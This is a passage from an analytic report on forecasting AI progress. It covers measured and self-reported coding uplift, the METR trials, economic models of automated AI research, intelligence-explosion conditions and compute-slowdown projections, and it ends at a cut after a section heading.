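| Uplift reached | Months, ceiling 1 | Months, ceiling 1.05 | Doubling time by then, ceiling 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 8 | 8 | 4.6 months |
| 10x | 16 | 14 | 3.7 months |
| 20x | 21 | 18 | 2.8 months |
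| 32x | 25 | 19 | 2.1 months |
| 100x | 33 | 22 | 0.9 months |

The two uplift curves are hard to tell apart for more than a year. With the ceiling, uplift reaches 20x three or four months earlier, and most of the difference between the curves comes after that. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's view that superexponential growth matters much less for forecasts based on uplift than for those based on time horizon.

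### Does some coding work always stay human?

The AI Futures Project set the ceiling above 1 because a ceiling of exactly 1 would mean that people always remain better than AI at some important coding tasks, which it considers unrealistic. That reasoning doesn't determine the exact value, and Kwa calls the choice of 1.05 somewhat arbitrary. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a ceiling of 1.01 gives a 20x uplift after 20 months and full automation after 34. A ceiling of 1.10 gives a 20x uplift after 16 months and full automation after 20. The choice of ceiling therefore has a modest effect on when the uplift reaches 20x, but a large effect on how long full automation takes after that, which falls from 14 months to 4.

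If AI's share of coding work has a ceiling below 100%, growth in uplift eventually flattens, as in an S-curve. For example, if 5% of the work always needs a person, uplift approaches but never reaches 20x. The economists Jones and Tonetti call the general version of this problem weak links. When tasks are poor substitutes for each other, the scarcest one limits total output, even if everything else is unlimited. Whether growth in uplift speeds up, stays exponential or levels off therefore depends on the last few percent of coding work. Researchers can't yet use measurements to tell these cases apart, because when AI does about half the work, the three columns in the first table differ by only about 10%.

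Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, suggests that AI systems may get better at narrow technical work faster than they become well aligned and sound in their reasoning. Weaknesses in alignment and reasoning have already limited uplift, so the past trend partly accounts for them, but he thinks the trend could slow if they became the main bottleneck.

A reader of the group's blog raised a different objection. Even a very high uplift in human programmers' output from AI doesn't show that a company could do without them, because multiplying the output of zero programmers still gives zero. The reader thinks evidence that AI can work independently should count for far more.

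The Automated Coder's definition partly answers this by comparing the loss of a company's AI with the loss of its human programmers. At an uplift of 20x, losing the AI would cut the company's coding output by 95%. The company should prefer to lose its programmers if AI could do their remaining tasks well enough to keep output above 5% of its present level. The AI could do those tasks quite badly and still meet this standard, but it would have to be able to do all of them, and we can't infer that from uplift alone.

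Kwa avoids the issue by deliberately setting a conservative ceiling of 1. Even so, in his median forecast, AI does 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Amdahl's law would then give an uplift of 100x, so very large gains don't require AI to take over every task.

### What controlled trials found

All these forecasts start from today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Earlier laboratory experiments found that AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster, but on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. Field studies found that programmers using AI produced 14% to 51% more output, measured in lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise those counts without making anyone more productive, for example by writing longer code.

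Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided both problems. They asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from large software projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. The developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI couldn't make the results look better by changing what counted as a task. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

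The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted time savings of nearly 40%. Becker and colleagues found evidence for 5 of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, but warned that many of these were specific to the setting. For instance, the developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had very high standards.

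METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows the uplift in both trials, calculated as 1 divided by the relative time taken.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| From August 2025, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
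| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

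A rough calculation shows how much such choices could matter. Suppose the original developers withheld tasks that made up a fifth of their working time, and AI would have cut the time for those tasks by 80%. Including them would raise the total time saved from 18% to 30%, and uplift from 1.22x to 1.44x. Uplift minus 1 would double, which would bring Kokotajlo's forecast forward by five months.

In the early 2025 result, uplift minus 1 was negative. Exponential growth can't turn a negative number positive, so the extrapolation's constant doubling time can apply only from some point after AI began to help.

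### What people say about their own uplift

Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, an uplift of 1.25x, but they had actually worked more slowly. The heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool within the company reported the same uplift for Sonnet 4.5, and that figure is the starting point for Kokotajlo's doubling time. The tools and the people were different, but it is hard to be confident that uplift minus 1 at Anthropic was 0.25 that September and not, say, 0.05.

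Kokotajlo's defence is that a steady bias shouldn't affect the doubling time. If staff always report three times the true value of uplift minus 1, the growth rate is still correct. But the two surveys covered different groups of people as well as different models, with 30 of the heaviest users in the first and 130 employees in the second. Another Anthropic survey of heavy users gave a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong started by wunan, so the choice of average alone can more than double uplift minus 1. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, thought the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and the coarseness of the answers.

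METR ran a more careful survey of its own between February and April 2026, covering 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It distinguished speed from value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the dashboard isn't worth days of work, so the researcher would never have built it by hand. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Subtracting 1 from each uplift gives 2 for speed and 0.4 to 1 for value, so the speed figure is one to more than two doublings higher, even though the same people answered both kinds of question.

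On one of the value questions, the median respondent recalled 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. Between the first two dates, uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months. At that pace, Kokotajlo's 4.25 doublings would take 29 months. Another year at the same pace would give 4.3x rather than 2.5x, so respondents expected growth to slow considerably.

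METR thinks these answers may be too high as well. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed gains in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so those who did may not be typical.

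An uplift of 2x is also ambiguous because it could mean that everyone works twice as fast or that the company has, in effect, twice as many programmers. Extra programmers help less than extra speed because they have to coordinate. In the AI Futures Model, quadrupling the number of programmers has the same effect as doubling their speed.

Anthropic's most recent figures are much higher. The Indian Express reported in November that, in informal Slack polls, staff estimated they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If this were true coding uplift, 20x would be less than one doubling away. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals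 doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Output might be a better guide to productivity than opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as in 2021–2024. But The Decoder reported that Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

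Kwa estimated what the figure implies for a researcher's total output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and research output is the square root of the product of code and everything else they do. If AI helps only with code, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa then varied how well code and other work can substitute for each other, and assumed that researchers divide their time to maximize their research output.

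| Substitution between code and other work | Speed of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (elasticity 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Medium (elasticity 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Strong (elasticity 2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The last column barely changes. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers shift time away from coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. When Kwa also assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

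This clever result determines a different quantity from the coding speedup that Kokotajlo's forecast depends on. That speedup ranges from 5x to 23x in the table, and the top of the range is already above his threshold for the Automated Coder. Data on how much time Anthropic's researchers now spend coding would narrow the range.

Either estimate also depends on whether a line of code accomplishes as much as it used to. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a central estimate of 1.8 leaves 4.4x, and Kwa's estimate of researcher output drops to about 2x. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and it has more than tripled since without the models becoming much wordier.

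Researchers may also produce a lot of code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Researchers may also enjoy working with AI and do more of it than is useful, which would violate his assumption about how they divide their time. One of Kwa's colleagues thought he had read too much into a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains has little value, the real increase in useful code is about 2.7x, and the square-root rule gives 1.6x. Kwa still thinks total output per researcher has probably more than doubled, with a central estimate of about 2.5x, partly because AI also helps with work other than coding.

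Epoch AI estimated how many hours of engineering effort each day's contributions to OpenAI's Codex software represented. Among 41 regular contributors, the share of working days that represented at least 12 hours of effort rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. The share that represented at least 24 hours rose from under 1% to 8%. These figures suggest a growing uplift from AI but don't measure it, because nobody knows how much these people would have produced without AI. The gains also seem very uneven, since three-quarters of working days in the latest quarter still fell short of 12 hours.

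## When does faster research make growth keep accelerating?

Writing code ten times as fast speeds up a company's AI progress by less than a factor of ten, because its researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. Each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last. Faster coding leads to lasting acceleration only if the resulting improvements in AI speed up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

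### From faster coding to better AI

In the AI Futures Model, coding labour and the compute set aside for experiments together determine experiment throughput, the rate at which a company completes experiments. The model combines them with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Either input can partly make up for a shortage of the other, but the more lopsided the mix gets, the less an extra unit of the plentiful input adds. A company with a thousand programmers and one chip would gain almost nothing from another programmer. A single setting, ρ, controls how quickly these gains shrink:

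throughput = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is experiment compute, L is coding labour and a is the weight on compute. If ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable. If ρ is close to 0, each doubling of labour multiplies throughput by the same factor. If ρ is negative, extra labour alone can't raise throughput above a ceiling. The model's median ρ is −0.155, which implies a ceiling, but the forecasters are very unsure how high it is. Their 90% range for infinitely fast coding is 2 to about 200 times today's pace. The table uses 20, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and holds experiment compute fixed.

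| Speed of coding | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x |
| 10x | 2.1x |
| 32x | 2.9x |
| 100x | 3.9x |
| 1,000x | 6.1x |
| No limit | 20x |

The model's median uplift for the Automated Coder is 32x. Throughput would nearly triple if that meant everyone coded 32 times as fast, but it would less than double if it meant the company had, in effect, 32 times as many programmers.

Experiments also differ in value, so the model multiplies throughput by research taste, or how much a researcher gets out of each experiment, to get research effort. It sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. At first it replaces only the weakest, so the company's average barely changes. Eventually everyone relies on the AI's judgement, and the average rises as fast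 as the AI improves. Nobody knows whether taste keeps multiplying by the same factor with each standard deviation far beyond the human range. If it does, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much out of each experiment as that researcher.

Research effort then raises software efficiency according to the Jones equation, and higher software efficiency raises effective compute. With more effective compute, the next AI is better at coding and has better research taste. After the Automated Coder arrives, further gains in coding matter less and less because experiment compute is limited, and research taste becomes the main source of acceleration.

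### Why a one-off speed-up fades

If research effort doubles overnight and then goes on growing at its old rate, the growth rate of software efficiency in the Jones equation doubles immediately. But researchers then reach the harder discoveries sooner, and growth falls back towards its old steady rate. The table uses the earlier example, in which effort grows 1.65x a year and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. The last column shows what would happen if ideas didn't get harder to find.

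| Years after effort doubles | Yearly software growth, Jones equation | Yearly software growth, no added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.7x | 2.7x |
| 0 | 7.4x | 7.4x |
| 1 | 4.2x | 7.4x |
| 2 | 3.4x | 7.4x |
| 4 | 2.9x | 7.4x |
| 6 | 2.8x | 7.4x |

In the Jones equation, a one-off doubling of effort eventually makes software four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, which equals about 1.4 years of ordinary progress. Effort would have doubled in that time anyway, so the one-off doubling brings later milestones forward by only one doubling time of effort.

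The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* in effect used the last column. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, this meant that a permanent 2x speed-up in research would double the growth rate of software forever, which the forecasters hadn't noticed. With this error, software in the example would be about 160,000 times as efficient after six years, compared with 1,500 times under the Jones equation.

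With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old one. Roughly two of those years came from a weaker effect of automation before that milestone, because the group now allowed for diminishing returns and expected less uplift from early AI systems. Including experiment compute, which the old model had left out, added about another year.

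### When feedback outruns difficulty

For growth to keep accelerating, better software has to keep raising research effort. Suppose effort rises as S^m, where S is software efficiency, so that doubling S multiplies effort by 2^m. The Jones equation gives a growth rate of G = R/S^β, where R is effort. Replacing R with S^m gives

G = S^(m − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if m is greater than β, slows down if m is smaller, and is exponential if the two are equal. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before. The rule from *AI 2027*, in which each doubling took 10% less time, corresponds to m exceeding β by about 0.15.

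This condition applies when nothing else is growing, but companies also keep adding researchers and chips. In the next table, β is 0.5 and these other inputs either stay fixed or raise effort by 1.65x a year.

| m | Other inputs fixed | Other inputs growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Growth slows | Settles at 2.7x a year |
| 0.25 | Growth slows | Settles at 7.4x a year |
| 0.4 | Growth slows | Settles at about 150x a year |
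| 0.5 | Steady growth | Growth rate doubles every 1.4 years |
| 0.6 | Growth accelerates | Accelerates to infinity on a definite date |

Feedback too weak to keep growth accelerating can therefore still raise the growth rate permanently. At an m of 0.25, software progress would accelerate for a while and then follow a steeper straight line on a logarithmic chart. The early part of that change could easily look like the start of endless acceleration.

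The value of m can also change. In the CES table, a 5x increase in coding speed, from 2x to 10x, raises throughput by about two-thirds, but a 10x increase, from 100x to 1,000x, raises it by only a little over half. Faster coding alone can't keep m above β, because its contribution shrinks towards zero as throughput approaches the ceiling.

### A software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, considered what would happen if AI fully automated AI research and the amount of hardware then stayed fixed. They call self-sustaining acceleration under those conditions a software intelligence explosion.

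Their toy model starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after requires 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling requires only three papers and the requirement keeps rising by half each time, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings get faster only if the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

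Eth and Davidson summarise this with a return, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the notation used above, r is m/β, and an explosion requires r to exceed 1. Epoch AI's median estimate of r was 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for new capabilities and better post-training, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at about 1 to 4.

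They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, which let researchers run more experiments and make the easy discoveries at each new scale. At an r of 2, each doubling would take 71% as long as the last, and at 0.5 it would take twice as long. Software could still improve a lot even if each doubling took longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold within a year.

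Counting AI researchers this way treats many copies of a mediocre researcher as a substitute for one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. In Tadepalli's model, AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks and must also do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both.

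Tadepalli estimated the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07, which is barely above the threshold. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Because existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. The model also leaves out experiment compute, and including it would make an explosion less likely.

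*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the threshold in ECI points. It multiplies the return on research effort by how much effort rises with AI capability and by how much capability rises with better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. Under the paper's estimates, that requires each extra ECI point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper calculates from engineers' reports of their own uplift that the gain had been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though it was rising.

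This comparison is sensitive to its assumption that software efficiency and research effort both grow 3x a year. If software efficiency instead grew 10x a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, and effort still grew 3x, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the feedback would already be strong enough to keep growth accelerating. But research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold again. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

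### Acceleration from research taste alone

The AI Futures Project expects research taste to drive any software intelligence explosion. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so it can raise research effort even after throughput reaches its ceiling. The group calls it a "taste-only singularity" when, after full automation, improvements in taste are enough to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. In this case, m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute.

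With Lifland's parameters in December 2025, 38% of simulations had a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in research taste alone make each doubling faster than the last. In his median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. *AI 2027* had assumed an r of about 2, and 17% of the new simulations had an r at least that high. In the full model, growing compute and better coding also contribute, so progress could stay very fast without a taste-only singularity.

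The forecasters had no direct measurements of how quickly AI's taste improves, so they estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on other tasks.

### Testing AI's research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, provided one of the first direct measurements. They wrote eight AI research tasks and gave each model 40 hours of computing time on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A sample task, which they published but didn't use, is to choose documents from a large pile of raw web text for training a small language model in nine languages. The tested model only designs experiments and interprets results. A separate AI, the same in every run, writes and runs the code so that the tested model's coding ability doesn't affect its score.

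At least two human experts also attempted each task, 24 in all, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt. They measured taste by the compute needed to reach a given result, so a model that matches the expert's score in half the computing time has a taste of 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x, with a 95% interval of 1.15x to 4.4x. The best models' taste had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

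The models' final scores improved much more steadily. Relative to the experts, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023, with no clear acceleration. One possible reason for the difference is that extra compute improves scores only slowly. If doubling the compute raises an expert's score by 5%, a model that scores 5% higher counts as having twice the taste. The AI Futures Model needs this measure of taste, but small changes in scores can change it a lot.

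The ECI lets us compare these results with β. After December 2025, taste doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, according to the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use.

| Source of estimate | ECI points per doubling of taste | Implied m |
|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal*, before December 2025 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| Kokotajlo's parameters, August 2026 | about 8 | 0.6 |
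| *TasteVal*, since December 2025 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

In his simpler model, Thomas Kwa puts β between 0.3 and 1. With those values, the older trend would almost never produce a taste-only singularity, and the newer one almost always would. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the newer rate into the AI Futures Model and kept Kokotajlo's other parameters, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that taste in large-scale research improves as fast as taste on their tasks.

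There are good reasons to doubt the second assumption. The tasks came with a quick and reliable score, which researchers at AI companies often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' taste fell by about half, but the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. Both models lost a similar proportion, so there was no sign that the growth rate would differ. The benchmark also doesn't test how well models choose which problems to work on.

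The models' solutions weren't very original. Of 540 that an AI judge classified, most tuned or combined known methods, some modified a known method, and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent anything either. However, the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this.

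*TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic, comes closer to testing the choice of problems. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and models must predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time, and models do worse. However, a reader established in a discussion of the benchmark that the researchers could confer and revise their judgements, while the models couldn't. Before conferring, the researchers agreed with each other no more often than chance. The result may therefore reflect the value of conferring as much as the models' judgement.

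### Can better thinking replace experiment compute?

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI can multiply the number of researchers but not the number of chips. If every new idea needs a large experiment, the available compute will soon limit how fast research can go.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the possibility of an explosion depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, which is 1/(1 − ρ) in the CES formula. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 gives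 a σ of 0.87, which is below 1, but growth in the model can keep accelerating without that condition because taste multiplies throughput from outside the CES formula.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. A large increase in compute per employee would suggest that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

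Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Frontier models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. The new estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

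The data are too weak to show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies should randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, or at least ask managers how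 much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

Eth and Davidson have several replies to the objection. One is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. If they need experiments close to the size of the best current models, the company would use the better algorithms to train more capable models with the same compute, so a full-scale experiment would still need as much compute as before.

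Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If researchers can always learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they get a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of experiments they can run, but the ceiling still applies. To get past it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

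That ability is part of research taste, so the disagreement about compute is largely about whether taste can keep improving once AI has surpassed the best people. *TasteVal* gives the optimistic side some support, since the models got more from the same chip. But its tasks were small enough for one chip, so the benchmark can't measure how well AI would choose experiments that need thousands of chips.

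### Large gains without acceleration

Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, leaves out most of what could cause a software intelligence explosion. It has no separate research taste and no point at which AI does all the work. In his equation, software efficiency S improves at the rate

(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, f is the share of research that AI automates and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. This corresponds to a ρ of 0, which is more generous than the AI Futures Model because extra labour never hits a ceiling.

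Feedback comes only from the rise in f. When AI does nearly all the work, 1/(1 − f) grows roughly as S^v, where v measures how readily greater ability turns into automation. Research effort then grows as S^(αv), so m is αv. In Kwa's parameter ranges, m is between about 0.02 and 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. Feedback therefore never exceeds the effect of rising difficulty in these ranges, and growth can become superexponential only if the supply of labour or compute grows superexponentially.

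Even so, most of Kwa's simulations give 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Software efficiency rises at least 1,000-fold, and he puts the upper end at ten million-fold in one passage and a hundred million-fold in another. These totals don't require unusual growth rates, since software efficiency would rise about two-million-fold in nine years if it kept improving 5x a year, the rate he assumes for early 2026.

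In the model, growth in compute contributes more to research output than growth in labour does. The forecast therefore depends on companies continuing to expand their computing power, though Kwa assumes they do so more slowly after 2029. Someone who rejects every argument for an intelligence explosion could still expect enormous changes by 2035 if computing power keeps growing.

### How an acceleration might end

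Even if m exceeds β, it may not stay above it. AI will probably improve some parts of AI development much faster than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI reduces the compute one of them needs to almost nothing but can't improve the other, overall efficiency can only double. Some improvements also have a low maximum. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient.

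The time it takes to build each model also limits acceleration. The equations above treat feedback as continuous, but a company has to design and train a better model before that model can help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite improvement, so growth can't reach infinity by that date, though it can still be superexponential.

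Eth and Davidson expect training times to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way but thinks they are very unlikely to approach zero. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but such changes soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same, and deeper improvements take longer.

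Ord therefore thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through four phases. In the first, people do the research and growth is exponential at a human pace. In the second, AI takes over the research, the generation time shrinks towards a machine timescale, and growth becomes superexponential. In the third, the generation time has reached its minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster. In the fourth, AI approaches some upper limit and growth levels off.

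For example, suppose each cycle doubles software efficiency, the first takes six months, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and none can take less than one month. Growth accelerates for 17 cycles, or about 50 months, and by then software is 130,000 times as efficient. After that, efficiency doubles every month, or grows about 4,000x a year. Without the one-month minimum, efficiency would reach infinity after 60 months. Efficiency grows identically for the first 50 months with or without the minimum, so nobody could tell from the growth figures alone that the acceleration was about to end.

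The final limit could be far above human ability or not much beyond it. The possible causes Ord lists for such a limit include the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and a lack of training data for skills that are hard to put into words. An explosion could therefore stop well short of the greatest physically possible intelligence.

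## What could keep growth steady or slow it down?

AI progress has so far depended on companies multiplying their computing power every year, which they can't do indefinitely. If compute growth slows before AI can do much of the research, progress will slow too. If AI takes over research at about the same time as compute growth slows, the speedup from automation could partly offset the slowdown.

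### If compute grows half as fast

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay longer time horizons. In its model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and software efficiency follows the Jones equation, with research effort consisting only of experiment compute. Within months, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at a fixed multiple, s, of the growth rate of experiment compute. The paper also assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute.

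The last step uses the historical record. Time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this means that 1% more effective compute always lengthened the horizon by the same percentage, γ. Then

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + s) × growth rate of research compute

These are continuous rates, so halving the rate turns growth of 4x a year into growth of 2x a year. With the paper's figures of about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for s, the multiplier is 0.89. If research compute grows 4x a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original figure of seven months. At 2x a year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

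For future compute, the paper uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025. In those projections, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it starts. If the growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone due one year later arrives a year late, and one due five years later arrives five years late. The delay therefore depends on the trend that the forecaster extrapolates. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three to four hours in April 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months from there, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2029. If it doubles every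 129 days, METR's current estimate for models since 2023, it would reach that length in spring 2028, before a slowdown that year could cause much delay.

Horizon growth sped up in 2024 without any reported speed-up in training compute, which also weakens the paper's premise that the relationship between the two is constant. Another technique as productive as reinforcement learning could make horizons grow faster than the formula allows.

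The paper tested its formula on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizon within each family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the models used their compute. The largest models' horizons levelled off a little. If that is a real effect, slowdowns would delay a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by seven years instead of two.

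The model assumes that software-only acceleration can't happen, so its results aren't evidence against it. In a variant that includes research labour, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that variant counts only OpenAI's human staff as labour, which grows 1.6x a year. If compute for experiments turns out not to limit automated research, the forecast holds only until AI does much of the research.

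### OpenAI's spending plans have nearly doubled

The projection behind that forecast is already out of date. Reuters' *OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to spend $350 billion on rented servers through 2030, plus $100 billion on backup capacity. By early 2026 the total was $665 billion, nearly $440 billion of it for training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reported that a company presentation in July put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion. Stan cautions that some of the increase may come from a broader definition.

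Compute growth in 2026 is close to the old trend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025 and projects similar growth in 2026. This is consistent with the slowdown paper, which also forecast fast growth until about 2028.

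Even the larger budget implies a slowdown. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and $856 billion in total from 2026 to 2030, its spending grows about 1.64x a year on average. With chips getting 1.3 to 1.5 times as cost-effective each year, its compute would grow 2.1x to 2.5x a year. By the paper's formula, horizons would then grow at 55–65% of the rate expected if compute grew 4x a year. But OpenAI nearly doubled its projection in ten months, so its plans for 2029 and 2030 may well change again.

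### An S-curve fitted to METR's results

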